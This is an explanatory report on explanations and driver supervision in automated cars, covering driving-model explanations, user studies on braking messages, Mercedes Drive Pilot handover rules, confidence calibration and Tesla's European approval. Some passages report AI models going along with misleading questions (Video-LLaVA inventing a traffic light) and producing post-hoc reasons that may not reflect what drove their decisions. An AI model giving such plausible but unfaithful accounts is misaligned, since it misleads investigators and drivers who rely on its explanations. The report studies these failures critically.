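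AutoVLA's high score also doesn't prove that its explanations are faithful, because the model responded only weakly to changes in what its text said. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) argues more generally that a consistent chain of reasoning may be either genuine step-by-step reasoning or an explanation after the fact. In a car, the text and the path can agree without one influencing the other, because both depend on the same images.

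### Asking misleading questions

People will also ask a driving model questions, some of which will contain mistakes. Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues presented a system that answers questions about why a simulated car acted as it did in *Explaining Autonomous Driving Actions with Visual Question Answering* (2023). In their follow-up, *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), they questioned Video-LLaVA, a general video question-answering model, about six driving scenes of 4 to 12 seconds.

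Video-LLaVA answered ordinary questions about three of the scenes correctly. When the researchers asked why a car was turning left, when it was actually turning right, the model answered that the car was avoiding oncoming traffic. After another leading question, it described a red traffic light in a scene that had no traffic light. In the last scene, a car drove through a red light, and the model wrongly answered that the light had turned green. The last error is the most dangerous, because an investigator who trusted the answer would overlook a real violation.

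Six hand-picked scenes cannot give an error rate. Video-LLaVA also did not drive the cars, so it could only guess at their reasons from the video. Alpamayo-1.5 both drives and answers questions, so the test is more relevant to it. A tester could ask "Why is the car turning left?" equally often during left turns, right turns and straight driving, and count how often the model corrects the question.

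Chembu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5 correctly answered 37 per cent of 7,285 questions about causes in traffic scenes. Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model it is built on, reached 71 per cent, and guessing would give about 46 per cent. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, which may help explain why Alpamayo-1.5 scored below chance. Chembu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA's consistency reward lowered the model's accuracy by tying its text to typical driving, but they did not retrain a model to test this.

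### Written reasons in a safety case

NVIDIA makes three main arguments for having Alpamayo-R1 write out its reasons: people can read them, software can check them while the car drives, and they improve training. The third argument has the best support and leaves an assessor the least to check. If a car drives better because its network trained on reasons, the maker can show this with driving results, without claiming that any particular sentence is true.

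A run-time check would compare the text with the path and raise an alarm when they disagree. At NVIDIA's consistency score of 0.83, the alarm would go off for about one decision in six, which is far too often for a driver. Engineers could still use the check to choose recordings for review. It would miss the crosswalk example, where the text and the path agree but the stated reason is false.

Engineers can also use the text as an index, for example to find every mention of traffic cones in thousands of hours of driving. The erasure tests suggest that most of those mentions will correspond to something in the images. A missing mention is much weaker evidence that there were no cones, because NVIDIA trained the model to leave out anything that did not affect the decision.

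Manalu and colleagues conclude that text can be plausible and respond to the scene without faithfully explaining the driving. If a maker wants to use such text as an explanation, the erasure tests proposed for heat maps apply here too, and they should check other likely causes as well as the object named in the text. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* suggests using Alpamayo 2 Super to train smaller models that fit in a car, and to write reasons for use in evaluating what those models do. Those reasons may describe the road correctly, but they come from a model that is not driving, so they are not evidence of why the smaller model chose its path.

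## Experiments on telling drivers what the car does and why

An accurate explanation of the car's driving may still not help the driver. To test whether it does, researchers usually write the explanations themselves and present them in a simulator or on a staged ride. They may then check whether people like the explanation, trust the car more, predict its behaviour better, or intervene in time when it makes a mistake.

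An explanation that improves how drivers feel does not necessarily improve how they respond. When the car from the earlier example brakes before an empty bridge, the message "Obstacle ahead" might make the driver calmer and more trusting, but also slower to press the accelerator.

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) adopts a common definition of trust as the attitude that a system will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust calibration means adjusting that attitude to match what the system can do. People who trust a system too much use it beyond its limits, and people who trust it too little leave a useful system switched off. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that much research still relies on one overall rating of trust, which cannot show whether the trust is justified.

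### Four versions of a braking message

In *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 students with driving licences drove a simulated 12 km course at Stanford University for about half an hour. The car braked by itself when something such as debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared ahead. About a second before the braking, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", and a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead". The fourth group heard no message.

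Afterwards the students rated how anxious, annoyed and frustrated they had felt, and how well the words "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" described the car. The simulator recorded collisions, speeding, traffic-light violations, missed stop signs, driving time and how often the car ran over the edge of the road.

Only the last of these driving measures differed significantly. Students who heard only that the car was braking ran over the edge 2.81 times on average (SD 1.68), compared with 1.06 times (SD 0.92) for those who heard both the action and the reason. Hearing only "Obstacle ahead" made no difference compared with silence. Koo and colleagues report no test of the combined message against silence, so the clearest finding is that announcing the braking without a reason was harmful.

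Even that finding is less certain than it looks. The reported statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011. If the six driving measures were independent and no message had any effect, at least one would give a result at least that extreme about 6 per cent of the time.

The two groups that heard a reason gave the car higher trust ratings than the other two (24.3 against 21.4). But the students felt worst with the combined message and best with "Obstacle ahead" alone. The paper describes the scores for feelings as averages where higher is better, yet the unhappiest group scored 15.57 and the happiest 11.75. The scores make more sense as sums of the three negative ratings, out of 30. The reported statistic also gives a p-value of about 0.02, although the paper prints it as below 0.001.

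### Why drivers disliked the safest message

Koo and colleagues think the combined message gave drivers too much to process at once. A driver who hears about both the car's action and the obstacle has to decide which to deal with first, while the car is already slowing. "Obstacle ahead" is shorter, and the driver can already feel the car braking.

They suggest that "Car is braking" had a different effect, because it implied that the car was in charge. The students still had to steer, but some may have become passive and drifted. With the reason added, they knew what to look for and could keep control of the car.

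This account is plausible, but the experiment did not measure mental load or who the students thought was responsible. Alternatively, the anxiety itself may have helped, because a nervous driver watches the road. If so, making the message more pleasant might also make it less safe.

Koo and colleagues recommend giving drivers both the action and the reason when safety is critical, and only the reason otherwise. To do this, a car must identify which situations are critical. Their simulated car always identified them correctly, and its messages were always true.

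### A person playing the automated car

*What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations in vehicles on the road. According to *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), an experimenter acted as the automated car, a method known as Wizard of Oz. A mixed-reality display showed passengers the vehicle's perception, its attention, or both, either constantly or only when the traffic was risky.

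A display that showed what the vehicle perceived, but not why it drove as it did, improved passengers' ratings of usability, trust, safety and their own awareness of the situation. It did not add to their mental load. Kim and colleagues also found that an estimate of traffic risk could be used to decide when to show an explanation, particularly for passengers who felt overwhelmed.

Other studies of timing suggest similar conclusions. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, collected ratings of how necessary an explanation was for 1,103 driving clips, and found that people wanted explanations most in emergencies and near-crashes. *Incorporating Explanations* also cites work by Haspiel and colleagues in which drivers preferred explanations just before the car acted rather than afterwards. A later project by Kim's group, *TimelyTale*, built a dataset for assessing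 when passengers want explanations.

These studies mostly show what people want. A display that appears only when the car estimates a high risk will be less distracting, but if the network does not detect a pedestrian, the estimated risk may stay low and leave the display blank, just when the driver most needs to know what the car has missed. A constant display of detected objects would at least let an attentive driver notice that the pedestrian was absent.

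Kim's experiment could not test this. The passengers may have trusted the "automated vehicle" more, but a person chose its movements, so a mistake on the display did not lead to a mistake in the driving.

### Vague, specific and half wrong

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Oxford asked in *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) whether passengers are better off not hearing about a car's small mistakes. In a simulator with a virtual-reality headset, 39 people each took three rides of about four to five and a half minutes. A voice announced what was on the road and why the car acted as it did.

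On one ride the explanations used words too vague to reveal any mistakes, such as "vehicle" for a bicycle and "traffic sign" for a traffic light. The other two rides used specific wording, with one error in 22 explanations on one ride and 12 in 24 on the other. Calling a car a van, for example, was an error. The car drove correctly every time. Passengers could not take over, but they could press a button when they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. The table shows the average number of button presses and the average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

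| Ride | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Wished to take over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.26 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.64 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.90 |

The paper's abstract suggests that using vague wording to hide errors made people feel less safe, but perceived safety hardly differed between the first two rides. Anxiety rose clearly on the half-wrong ride.

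The evidence on passengers' wish to take over is weaker. An earlier paper, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), compared only the first two rides and concluded that specific explanations made passengers think more about taking control (p = 0.037). The analysis of all three rides reports a significant difference only between the vague ride and the half-wrong one. Both papers and Omeiza's thesis, *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2022), report on the same 39 people, so they do not confirm one another.

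Whether a stronger wish to take over is good depends on the car. On these rides there was nothing to correct, so any intervention would have been unnecessary. In a Level 2 car, a driver who notices that the network keeps confusing pedestrians with cyclists should be more ready to intervene. Button presses correlated weakly with anxiety (0.31) and hardly at all with the wish to take over (0.15), which shows how loosely such measures are related.

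### Correct driving with a wrong explanation

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, published at a 2025 conference, tested wrong explanations on a larger group of 232 people, who watched videos online of a simulated car that drove properly. Each person saw nine situations three times, each time with a different explanation. For example, when the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation gave the pedestrian as the reason. The second gave a cyclist instead, and the third gave a cyclist and also described the car as merging right.

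| Explanation | Satisfaction with it (0–10) | Confidence in the driving (0–10) | Would rely on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 6.38 | 5.16 | 37% |
| Wrong reason | 3.13 | 3.68 | 24% |
| Wrong action and reason | 2.20 | 2.84 | 16% |

People rated the driving lower when the explanation was wrong, although the driving was identical. Confidence fell by a further 0.45 points when the car would have crashed if it had done what the explanation described.

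Kaufman and colleagues found this surprising, but it may be sensible, because a passenger cannot tell how the car's explanations are produced. If they come from the same perception that guides the car, an explanation that calls a pedestrian a cyclist is a reason to doubt the driving. The mistake is only weak evidence about the driving if a separate model writes the explanations after the fact.

The mistakes were also easy to catch, because the viewer could see the pedestrian and had probably watched the same scene with other explanations. In the earlier crosswalk example, by contrast, a passenger would see the pedestrian named in the text, feel the car slow, and have no reason to suspect that it was slowing for the van. The experiment therefore shows that obvious errors reduce trust, but not that people will notice plausible ones.

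Explanations that contain almost no information may also reassure people. Omeiza and colleagues cite research by Eiband and colleagues in which such "placebo" explanations had positive effects. In their own experiment, one passenger found the vague wording confusing but said its consistency gave them some confidence that the car knew what it was doing. Every ride included explanations, so the experiment could not test whether vague ones were better than none.

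Research outside driving gives further reason for concern. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent. When the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they trusted least. In an experiment reported in *CRiDiT* (2026), on 16 of 25 occasions when a system got worse, people did not revise their trust, and a constant warning had almost no visible effect. The researchers chose when to intervene instead of randomizing, so the experiment is weak evidence about which warnings work.

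### A true explanation that raises trust too far

A correct explanation can mislead a driver. Suppose a Level 2 car brakes unaided for 90 of every 100 cyclists in daylight, and the driver expects exactly that rate. At dusk it brakes for only 70. One evening, at 50 km/h, it starts to brake 15 metres from a cyclist. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of 6.4 m/s², close to an emergency stop, so the driver has good reason to trust the car less.

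With no message, the driver might lower the estimate to 75. If a voice says "Braking, cyclist ahead", the driver may be impressed that the car recognised the cyclist and raise the estimate to 95. The invented numbers below show what could happen with the next 100 cyclists at dusk.

| | No message | "Braking, cyclist ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| Driver expects the car to brake for | 75 | 95 |
| Car brakes for | 70 | 70 |
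| Driver brakes in time for | 27 of the other 30 | 15 of the other 30 |
| Cyclists in danger | 3 | 15 |

The message was true and might well have come from a faithful explanation method, but it gave the cause of the braking without mentioning that the braking was late. In a questionnaire, drivers would probably rate the car that explains itself higher on both liking and trust, even though their predictions and interventions became worse.

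A more useful message would tell the driver that the car detects cyclists late in this light, if the car can determine that. The driver would probably like this message less, but *When2Talk* (2026) cites evidence that communicating uncertainty can help people judge a system's capability.

### What an approval test would have to measure

UN Regulation No. 185 does not require explanations, but a manufacturer might claim in a safety case that its display helps drivers supervise the car or resume control. An assessor should then ask for evidence about drivers' predictions and interventions, since ratings of comfort and trust do not support the claim.

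To test how well drivers predict the car's behavior, the maker could stop a recording before the car acts and ask them whether it will brake and how sure they are. The recordings should include the network's real mistakes, with the explanations the car gave at the time. In the first CW-Net user study, drivers could do well simply by believing the display. To prevent this, some recordings should pair a sensible explanation with bad driving, and others a poor explanation with good driving.

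To test whether drivers intervene in time, an experiment must give them working controls and a car that sometimes fails. An intervention is in time if braking or steering can still prevent the collision. The experiment must also count needless interventions, because a display could make drivers so nervous that they brake when there is no danger. *Ozone* (2026) describes a simulator experiment that compared ten drivers with and without a display of hazards they appeared to have missed. It measured the share of successful takeovers and how steadily people drove.

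Ten drivers are too few to support approval. Suppose 60 per cent of drivers intervene in time without the display and 80 per cent with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the maker needs about 80 drivers in each group. Only the first failure each driver experiences should count, because drivers who have seen the car fail will expect it to fail again. One group should get no explanation and another should get one with no useful information, to separate the value of the content from the effect of hearing a reassuring voice.

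Researchers can safely stage most of these failures only in a simulator, but participants there do not risk injury. Koo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator differed from real driving, and they had to add a braking sound because it did not move. Simulated drives also include several emergencies in half an hour, while a driver on the road may go months without one. An acted ride provides real motion and traffic, but a human driver will not reproduce a neural network's mistakes. These experiments, with either method, do not show how drivers respond after hearing the same correct explanation a thousand times.

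*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) calls for repeated observation because, after a driving failure, a successful conversation with the car could restore a person's acceptance before the driving has improved. A carmaker could check for this after the car is approved by comparing how closely drivers watch the road, and how early they intervene, in the weeks before and after such a failure.

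## Mercedes Drive Pilot: returning control to a driver who was not watching

The students who heard "Obstacle ahead" in the Stanford simulator were already steering, whereas a driver at Level 3 may have been watching a film for ten minutes when they have to take over, and must work out what is happening on the road before doing anything useful. Drive Pilot, an option on Mercedes-Benz's S-Class and EQS saloons, was the first Level 3 system to win approval under international rules. The German Federal Motor Transport Authority granted the approval on 2 December 2021 (Hübner, 2021, *World's first approval for automatic lane-keeping system*). Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated versions of both cars in 2026, mainly for commercial reasons.

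The approval is based on UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, which took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. The amended text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), allows speeds up to 130 km/h, but only if the car can change lanes by itself while coming to a stop. The timings below come from the amended text.

### Where the system would switch on

Drive Pilot worked only in a narrow operational design domain. In 2022, SlashGear's *We Tried Mercedes' Self-Driving Electric Car That You Can Buy Today* described the system as needing daylight, fair weather, a motorway that Mercedes had mapped in detail, and a vehicle ahead to follow. It drove at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz fitted a sensor in the wheel arch to detect a wet road and microphones to pick up emergency vehicles, and duplicated the steering, brakes and electrical supply so the car could still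 be driven if one failed.

In December 2024 the German authority approved a Drive Pilot update that worked at up to 95 km/h under certain conditions. Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) lists watching television, reading a newspaper and working among the things a driver could then legally do.

### A handover in order

Suppose the car is following traffic at 60 km/h and rain begins to fall. Under the regulation, the handover proceeds as follows:

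1. **The system detects a limit.** The regulation separates planned events, such as the motorway exit on the route, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. For an unplanned event, the system must issue a transition demand as soon as it detects the problem.
2. **The demand begins.** The driver gets a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both, and a picture of hands on a steering wheel. The film on the car's screen stops. The car keeps driving and may slow down, but it should not stop unless the traffic requires it.
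3. **The demand escalates after four seconds at the latest.** From then on it must include a warning that the driver can feel, unless the car is standing still.
4. **The car begins to stop, ten seconds after the demand at the earliest.** It switches on the hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s². It should head for the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane.
5. **The car stands still.** The system switches off, and the driver cannot use it again until the next engine start. According to Mercedes-Benz's *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (2023), the car also places an emergency call and unlocks the doors.

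The ten seconds are the shortest time the car must wait before it begins to stop, although it may begin at once after a severe failure, such as a loss of power or of the brakes. The driver can still take over while the car is braking, which takes another 6.6 seconds from 95 km/h at 4 m/s². Good Morning America was therefore not strictly correct when it described the ten seconds as the time within which the driver must respond.

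The table shows how far the car travels if it keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s². The last column gives the minimum range at which the regulation requires the sensors to detect a road user ahead. The regulation gives no figure for 95 km/h, so that value is interpolated, as the regulation prescribes.

| Speed | Distance in 10 s | Further distance to stop | Minimum detection range |
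|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 46 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 83 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 150 m |

Daniel Sperling, a transport researcher at the University of California, Davis, told Good Morning America that he was sceptical of Level 3 because "a lot can happen in 10 seconds". That is true, but the system is still responsible for the driving during those seconds. Mercedes wrote in the same safety account that Drive Pilot would not rely on the driver to handle an urgent hazard.

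### When a driver counts as available

The system can hand over only to somebody who is able to drive, so the regulation requires it to check this continuously. It must issue a transition demand if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. At least two signs, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls, must also have confirmed within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. Otherwise the system gives a warning, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it issues a transition demand. Drive Pilot used a camera for this check. Perez (2022), in *Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot L3 Is Super Smooth (but Limited) Hands-Free Driving*, found that his face had to stay visible to the camera, although he could turn his head to watch a film.

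Under these limits, if a driver falls asleep just after the last confirmation, 30 seconds can pass before the warning, 15 more before the transition demand, and another 10 before the car begins to stop. At 95 km/h, the car will have travelled about 1.5 kilometres by the time it stops. This is acceptable if the car can keep driving safely for that long, which the regulation assumes. A manufacturer can choose shorter intervals, but a system that reacts to every long blink will interrupt drivers who are able to take over.

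### How long drivers take to respond

Much of the research on handovers measures take-over time, which usually runs from the request until the driver steers, brakes or switches the system off. In a simulator study by Gold and colleagues (2013), drivers given a shorter warning before an obstacle acted sooner but generally drove worse than those given a longer one. A short take-over time may therefore mean that the driver was well prepared, or that there was no time to look around first.

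Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) studied non-emergency handovers, which are closer to a normal transition demand. Drivers in their simulator responded more slowly, and their times varied more, after reading a magazine than after watching the road, and the slowest needed well over ten seconds. In a meta-analysis of take-over experiments, Zhang and colleagues (2019) also found that longer average times usually came with a wider spread. Average times were longer when drivers had been holding a device or looking at something other than the road, both of which Level 3 permits.

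An average says little about the drivers for whom a ten-second allowance is too short. Suppose take-over times have a median of 4 seconds and a long tail towards slow responses, so that their logarithms follow a bell curve. These invented numbers show what happens when only the spread changes:

| Spread (SD of the logarithm) | Mean | Over 10 seconds | Late in 10,000 handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.3 s | 1.1% | 110 |
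| 0.6 | 4.8 s | 6.3% | 630 |

The mean rises by only half a second, but nearly six times as many drivers respond late. When a driver responds late, the car begins to stop on the motorway. If it stops in its own lane, the traffic behind has to avoid it. A driver who wakes up during the braking may also grab the wheel at a dangerous moment.

Small experiments can hardly measure this tail. By the same calculation as for failure-free driving, a manufacturer would have to test about 300 drivers, all of whom take over within ten seconds, to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of drivers need longer. The sample should include people who are tired, elderly or absorbed in their work, and none of them should expect the request.

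### Hands on the wheel and eyes on the road

During a transition demand, the regulation allows the system to switch off when the driver takes hold of the wheel, but only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive. It can confirm this by detecting that the driver is looking mainly at the road, is looking at the mirrors, or has turned their head towards the driving task.

A driver who is holding the wheel can also switch the system off by braking harder than the car does, and the text sets no separate test of attention for this. That is sensible in an emergency, when the car should not override a driver who has seen a child on the road. But it also lets a startled driver grip the wheel, brake hard and take control before looking in a mirror.

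Even the gaze test shows only where the driver is looking. Suppose roadworks close the right-hand lane ahead, and a motorcyclist is coming up fast on the left. Two seconds after the takeover demand, the driver has both hands on the wheel and is looking at the cones. The system confirms that the driver is attentive and hands over control, and the driver steers left into the motorcyclist's path. To avoid this, the driver needed to know what was behind the car and how fast it was approaching, which takes several glances and some time to think. A driver who grabs the wheel within two seconds has probably had less time for this than one who takes six.

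An assessor can test awareness more directly by blanking the simulator's screen after the handover and asking the driver where the other vehicles were. A better test is to place the motorcyclist in the scene and count how many drivers avoid a collision, because this measures how drivers act on what they know. Either test could also show whether a short explanation in the transition demand, such as "right lane closed", helps the driver or only uses up some of the ten seconds.

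### What the network must notice, and when

The procedure depends on its first step, the network detecting that it has reached a limit. If it does not, the driver receives no demand to take over and goes on watching the film.

Planned events are the easiest to handle because the system can read them from a map. The regulation requires it to issue the demand early enough that, if nobody responds, the car will stop before the event. At 95 km/h that takes about 350 metres, and the map shows the end of the motorway many kilometres ahead. Dusk and light rain usually come on slowly enough for the system to measure them and issue a demand in time.

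A sudden obstacle leaves no time for a handover. At the minimum detection range of 83 metres, a car travelling at 95 km/h is 3.1 seconds from a stationary vehicle. Braking at 5 m/s², the deceleration on which the regulation bases these ranges, takes 70 metres. The car therefore has about half a second to recognise the vehicle and apply the brakes, which is too little time for the person in the driving seat to help. Real sensors may detect obstacles beyond the minimum range, but a system would need to recognise an obstacle 264 metres away to give ten seconds' notice.

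The network must therefore handle everything that appears at short range and detect well in advance when it is about to lose that ability. The second task is harder to test. The regulation requires continuous self-checks for failures and sensor range, and states that a single perception malfunction should not lead to a hazardous event even when no component has failed. Self-checks can easily detect a failed camera, but a functional insufficiency may produce no fault signal.

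### Confidence scores

The obvious place to look for a warning is the network's own confidence. A network that classifies objects usually computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₖ))

Here sᵢ is the raw score for class i and k is the number of classes. If a network scores an area of the image 5 for "clear road", 1 for "vehicle" and 0 for "pedestrian", it gives "clear road" about 98 per cent. The percentages always add up to 100, so they only compare the classes with one another and leave no share for an object the network was not trained to recognise. An overturned lorry whose white roof looks slightly more like sky than like a vehicle can therefore get a very high percentage for the wrong class.

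Moving away from familiar input can even raise the confidence score. In networks like PilotNet, whose layers add up weighted inputs and set negative results to zero, the raw scores eventually change linearly as the input moves farther in one direction. Suppose two classes differ by 2 points, which gives the leading class 88 per cent confidence. Three times as far out, the difference could be 6 points and the confidence 99.8 per cent, although the network has even less experience of such input. The limited range of pixel values restricts how far a camera image can move, but nothing in the formula makes the confidence fall when an image is unfamiliar.

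Developers can correct confidence scores using recordings for which they know the right answers. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 95 per cent of the detections scored at 95 per cent are right. Calibration helps, but it may hold only on average. Suppose that 98 per cent of the recordings show clear weather and 2 per cent show fog. Among detections scored at 95 per cent, the network is right 96 per cent of the time in clear weather but only 46 per cent of the time in fog. Overall it is right exactly 95 per cent of the time, so the scores count as calibrated even though the network is wrong more often than right in fog. An assessor should ask for calibration figures for each condition in the operational design domain, and should not expect them to hold outside it.

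### Monitors that run alongside the network

A network's own confidence is unreliable in the cases that matter most, so engineers add run-time monitors, separate programs that check during the drive whether the network is likely to be right. One approach compares the values inside the network with those from the training images and raises an alarm when they look unusual. Another runs several separately trained networks and treats disagreement as a warning, but networks trained on the same recordings may all make the same mistake. Comparing sensors often gives stronger evidence. Mercedes combined cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, because they work on different physical principles. For example, white paint that causes an error in a camera does not affect lidar in the same way.

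Most of these monitors produce only a number, so an engineer who sees it rise does not learn why. Salvi, Weiss and Trapp have developed a monitor that uses fuzzy rules to state which conditions make perception unreliable. In fuzzy logic, a condition can hold to a degree between 0 and 1. An invented example is the rule "if rain is heavy and light is low, then pedestrian detection is unreliable". One evening, the rain might count as heavy to degree 0.7 and the light as low to degree 0.5. Fuzzy logic commonly handles "and" by taking the smaller degree, so the rule would apply to degree 0.5. The monitor could issue a warning when that degree exceeds a chosen threshold.

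Such rules are useful to an assessor, who can read them, look for missing conditions, and check each one against recordings of rain at dusk. The maker can also turn a rule into a limit of the operational design domain. The rules are more limited as explanations, because they describe when errors tend to occur, not what goes wrong inside the network, and can include only conditions that the car measures. Rules about rain and light would not cover an overturned lorry on a dry road at noon.

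The monitor also has to demand a take-over early enough for the driver to respond. Suppose perception becomes unsafe when the rule applies to degree 0.8, and the monitor issues a demand at 0.5. If the degree rises by 0.02 a second as a shower builds up, the driver has 15 seconds. If the car drives into a cloudburst and the degree rises by 0.1 a second, the driver has only 3. A lower threshold gives the driver more time, but it also produces demands in weather that the network could have handled. Those extra demands can be harmful, since in the first row of invented take-over times about one demand in a hundred ends with the car braking to a stop. No threshold is low enough for the cloudburst, because ten seconds before perception becomes unsafe there is no rain to measure. The car therefore has to be able to slow down and continue on its other sensors.

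A manufacturer can avoid many of these problems by keeping the system out of difficult conditions. The car can check for daylight, a dry and mapped motorway, low speed and a vehicle ahead without relying on the neural network's estimate of its own reliability. This was a sound way to make Level 3 approvable in 2021, but drivers could use the system on few journeys.

### Why Mercedes went back to Level 2

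Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. The company left it out of the renewed S-Class early in 2026, citing weak demand and high production costs. The renewed EQS also came without it. Jörg Burzer, the company's technology chief, later conceded that Drive Pilot had come too early. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also mentions changes among suppliers. These reports concern new cars, and none describes a withdrawal of the approval or a safety defect.

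Other makers reached similar decisions. S&P Global (2026) reports that BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in the renewed 7 Series, and that Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025. BMW's head of development said demand was not yet high enough for Level 3 to be profitable.

It is less clear whether Mercedes will return to Level 3. The French article *Mercedes était 'trop en avance' sur la conduite sans les mains* says the company means to skip it and go straight to Level 4. But WardsAuto cites company representatives as saying that Mercedes is working on a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h), and Auto.cz reports that Burzer was still talking about such a version in October 2026, though he gave no date. Mercedes therefore seems more likely to have postponed Level 3 than abandoned it. A successor might also follow different rules, since GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a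 Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems from No. 157 if they already have approval under No. 185.

Meanwhile, Mercedes is introducing MB.Drive Assist Pro, which also works in cities and can turn at junctions and respond to traffic lights. Fakti.bg's *Mercedes launches MB.Drive Assist Pro in Germany* reports that the system will launch there in the first half of 2027 and uses NVIDIA's Alpamayo software. It has 27 sensors but no lidar, which Mercedes said in 2024 was essential for Level 3. The new system is Level 2, so the driver has to watch the road and recognise the system's limits. It can drive in far more places because it does not have to recognise those limits itself ten seconds ahead.

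## Tesla's supervised system in Europe: a driver who must watch the network's decisions

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes in towns and on motorways, and handles junctions, roundabouts and lane changes. But it is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road and is responsible for whatever the network does. Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026) reports that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in Europe to approve it on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of testing. In October Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving (TAD) in Europe. By early December eleven other EU countries had accepted the Dutch approval, and an EU committee may vote on 15 December on extending the approval to the whole EU.

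Mercedes had to give a Drive Pilot driver ten seconds' notice before the car began to stop. The rules for Tesla's system assume that the driver is already watching, so Tesla does not have to give any warning before the network makes a mistake. The safety of Tesla's system therefore depends on how well drivers supervise a network that is usually right.

### An exemption from Regulation No. 171

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, sets the rules for Level 2 systems. It allows for the possibility that a system may fail to recognise some conditions, and relies on the driver to compensate. It also warns that the better a system is, the less closely its driver is likely to supervise it. Manufacturers must submit their documentation to an audit, put the car through track and road tests, and monitor it in use.

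Regulation No. 171 already allows hands-free driving on motorways. In the Netherlands, TAD also works hands-free on city streets and country roads, where it can start manoeuvres by itself. A new series of amendments, which applies in the EU from January 2027, covers such manoeuvres. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), Norway's delegate feared the amendments would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China's delegate asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies.

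The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, says in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that even the new series may not cover everything that TAD does.

RDW therefore used Article 39 of *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), which covers technology that conflicts with existing rules. The manufacturer must explain the conflict, describe how it ensures at least equivalent safety, and prove this with test results. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval for its own territory, which other member states may accept in writing. The European Commission decides for the whole Union after the member states vote in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. If the Commission refuses, RDW must revoke its approval six months later.

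A yes vote would affect other manufacturers too. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) explains that Article 40 would then require the Commission to start adapting the ordinary rules by proposing amendments to Regulation No. 171. ETSC objects that a committee meeting behind closed doors would in effect set policy on hands-free driving in towns. Ford obtained approval for BlueCruise under the same article, but only for certain motorways.

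### What RDW tested

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June 2026, describes more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in extreme weather. Test cars had also driven 1.8 million kilometres in Europe with the system, and RDW compared data from those drives with data from recent Teslas without it. RDW's own experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

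This is much more than a fixed test with a pass mark, but RDW has not published its criteria or findings, so outsiders cannot judge the result. People in test cars know they are there to catch mistakes, and probably watch more closely than an owner driving to work. If the test cars had fewer collisions in the comparison, their drivers' closer attention could explain part of the difference.

RDW softened its main safety claim within two months. In April it said that strict driver monitoring made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in June it called the system "at least as safe". Both times RDW attributed the system's safety to driver monitoring, so the evidence about that monitoring is especially important. In April ETSC asked RDW to publish this evidence, along with any measurements of how hands-free driving affects reaction times.

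Tesla claims that collisions are up to seven times less likely per kilometre with FSD than in manual driving, according to GB News' *Tesla's self-driving technology approved in Europe for first time*. This comparison can mislead if drivers use the system mostly on easier roads or take over when traffic becomes difficult. In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given Dutch and Swedish regulators statistics that independent researchers called misleading marketing, according to EVXL's *Dutch Minister Backs RDW On Tesla FSD* (2026).

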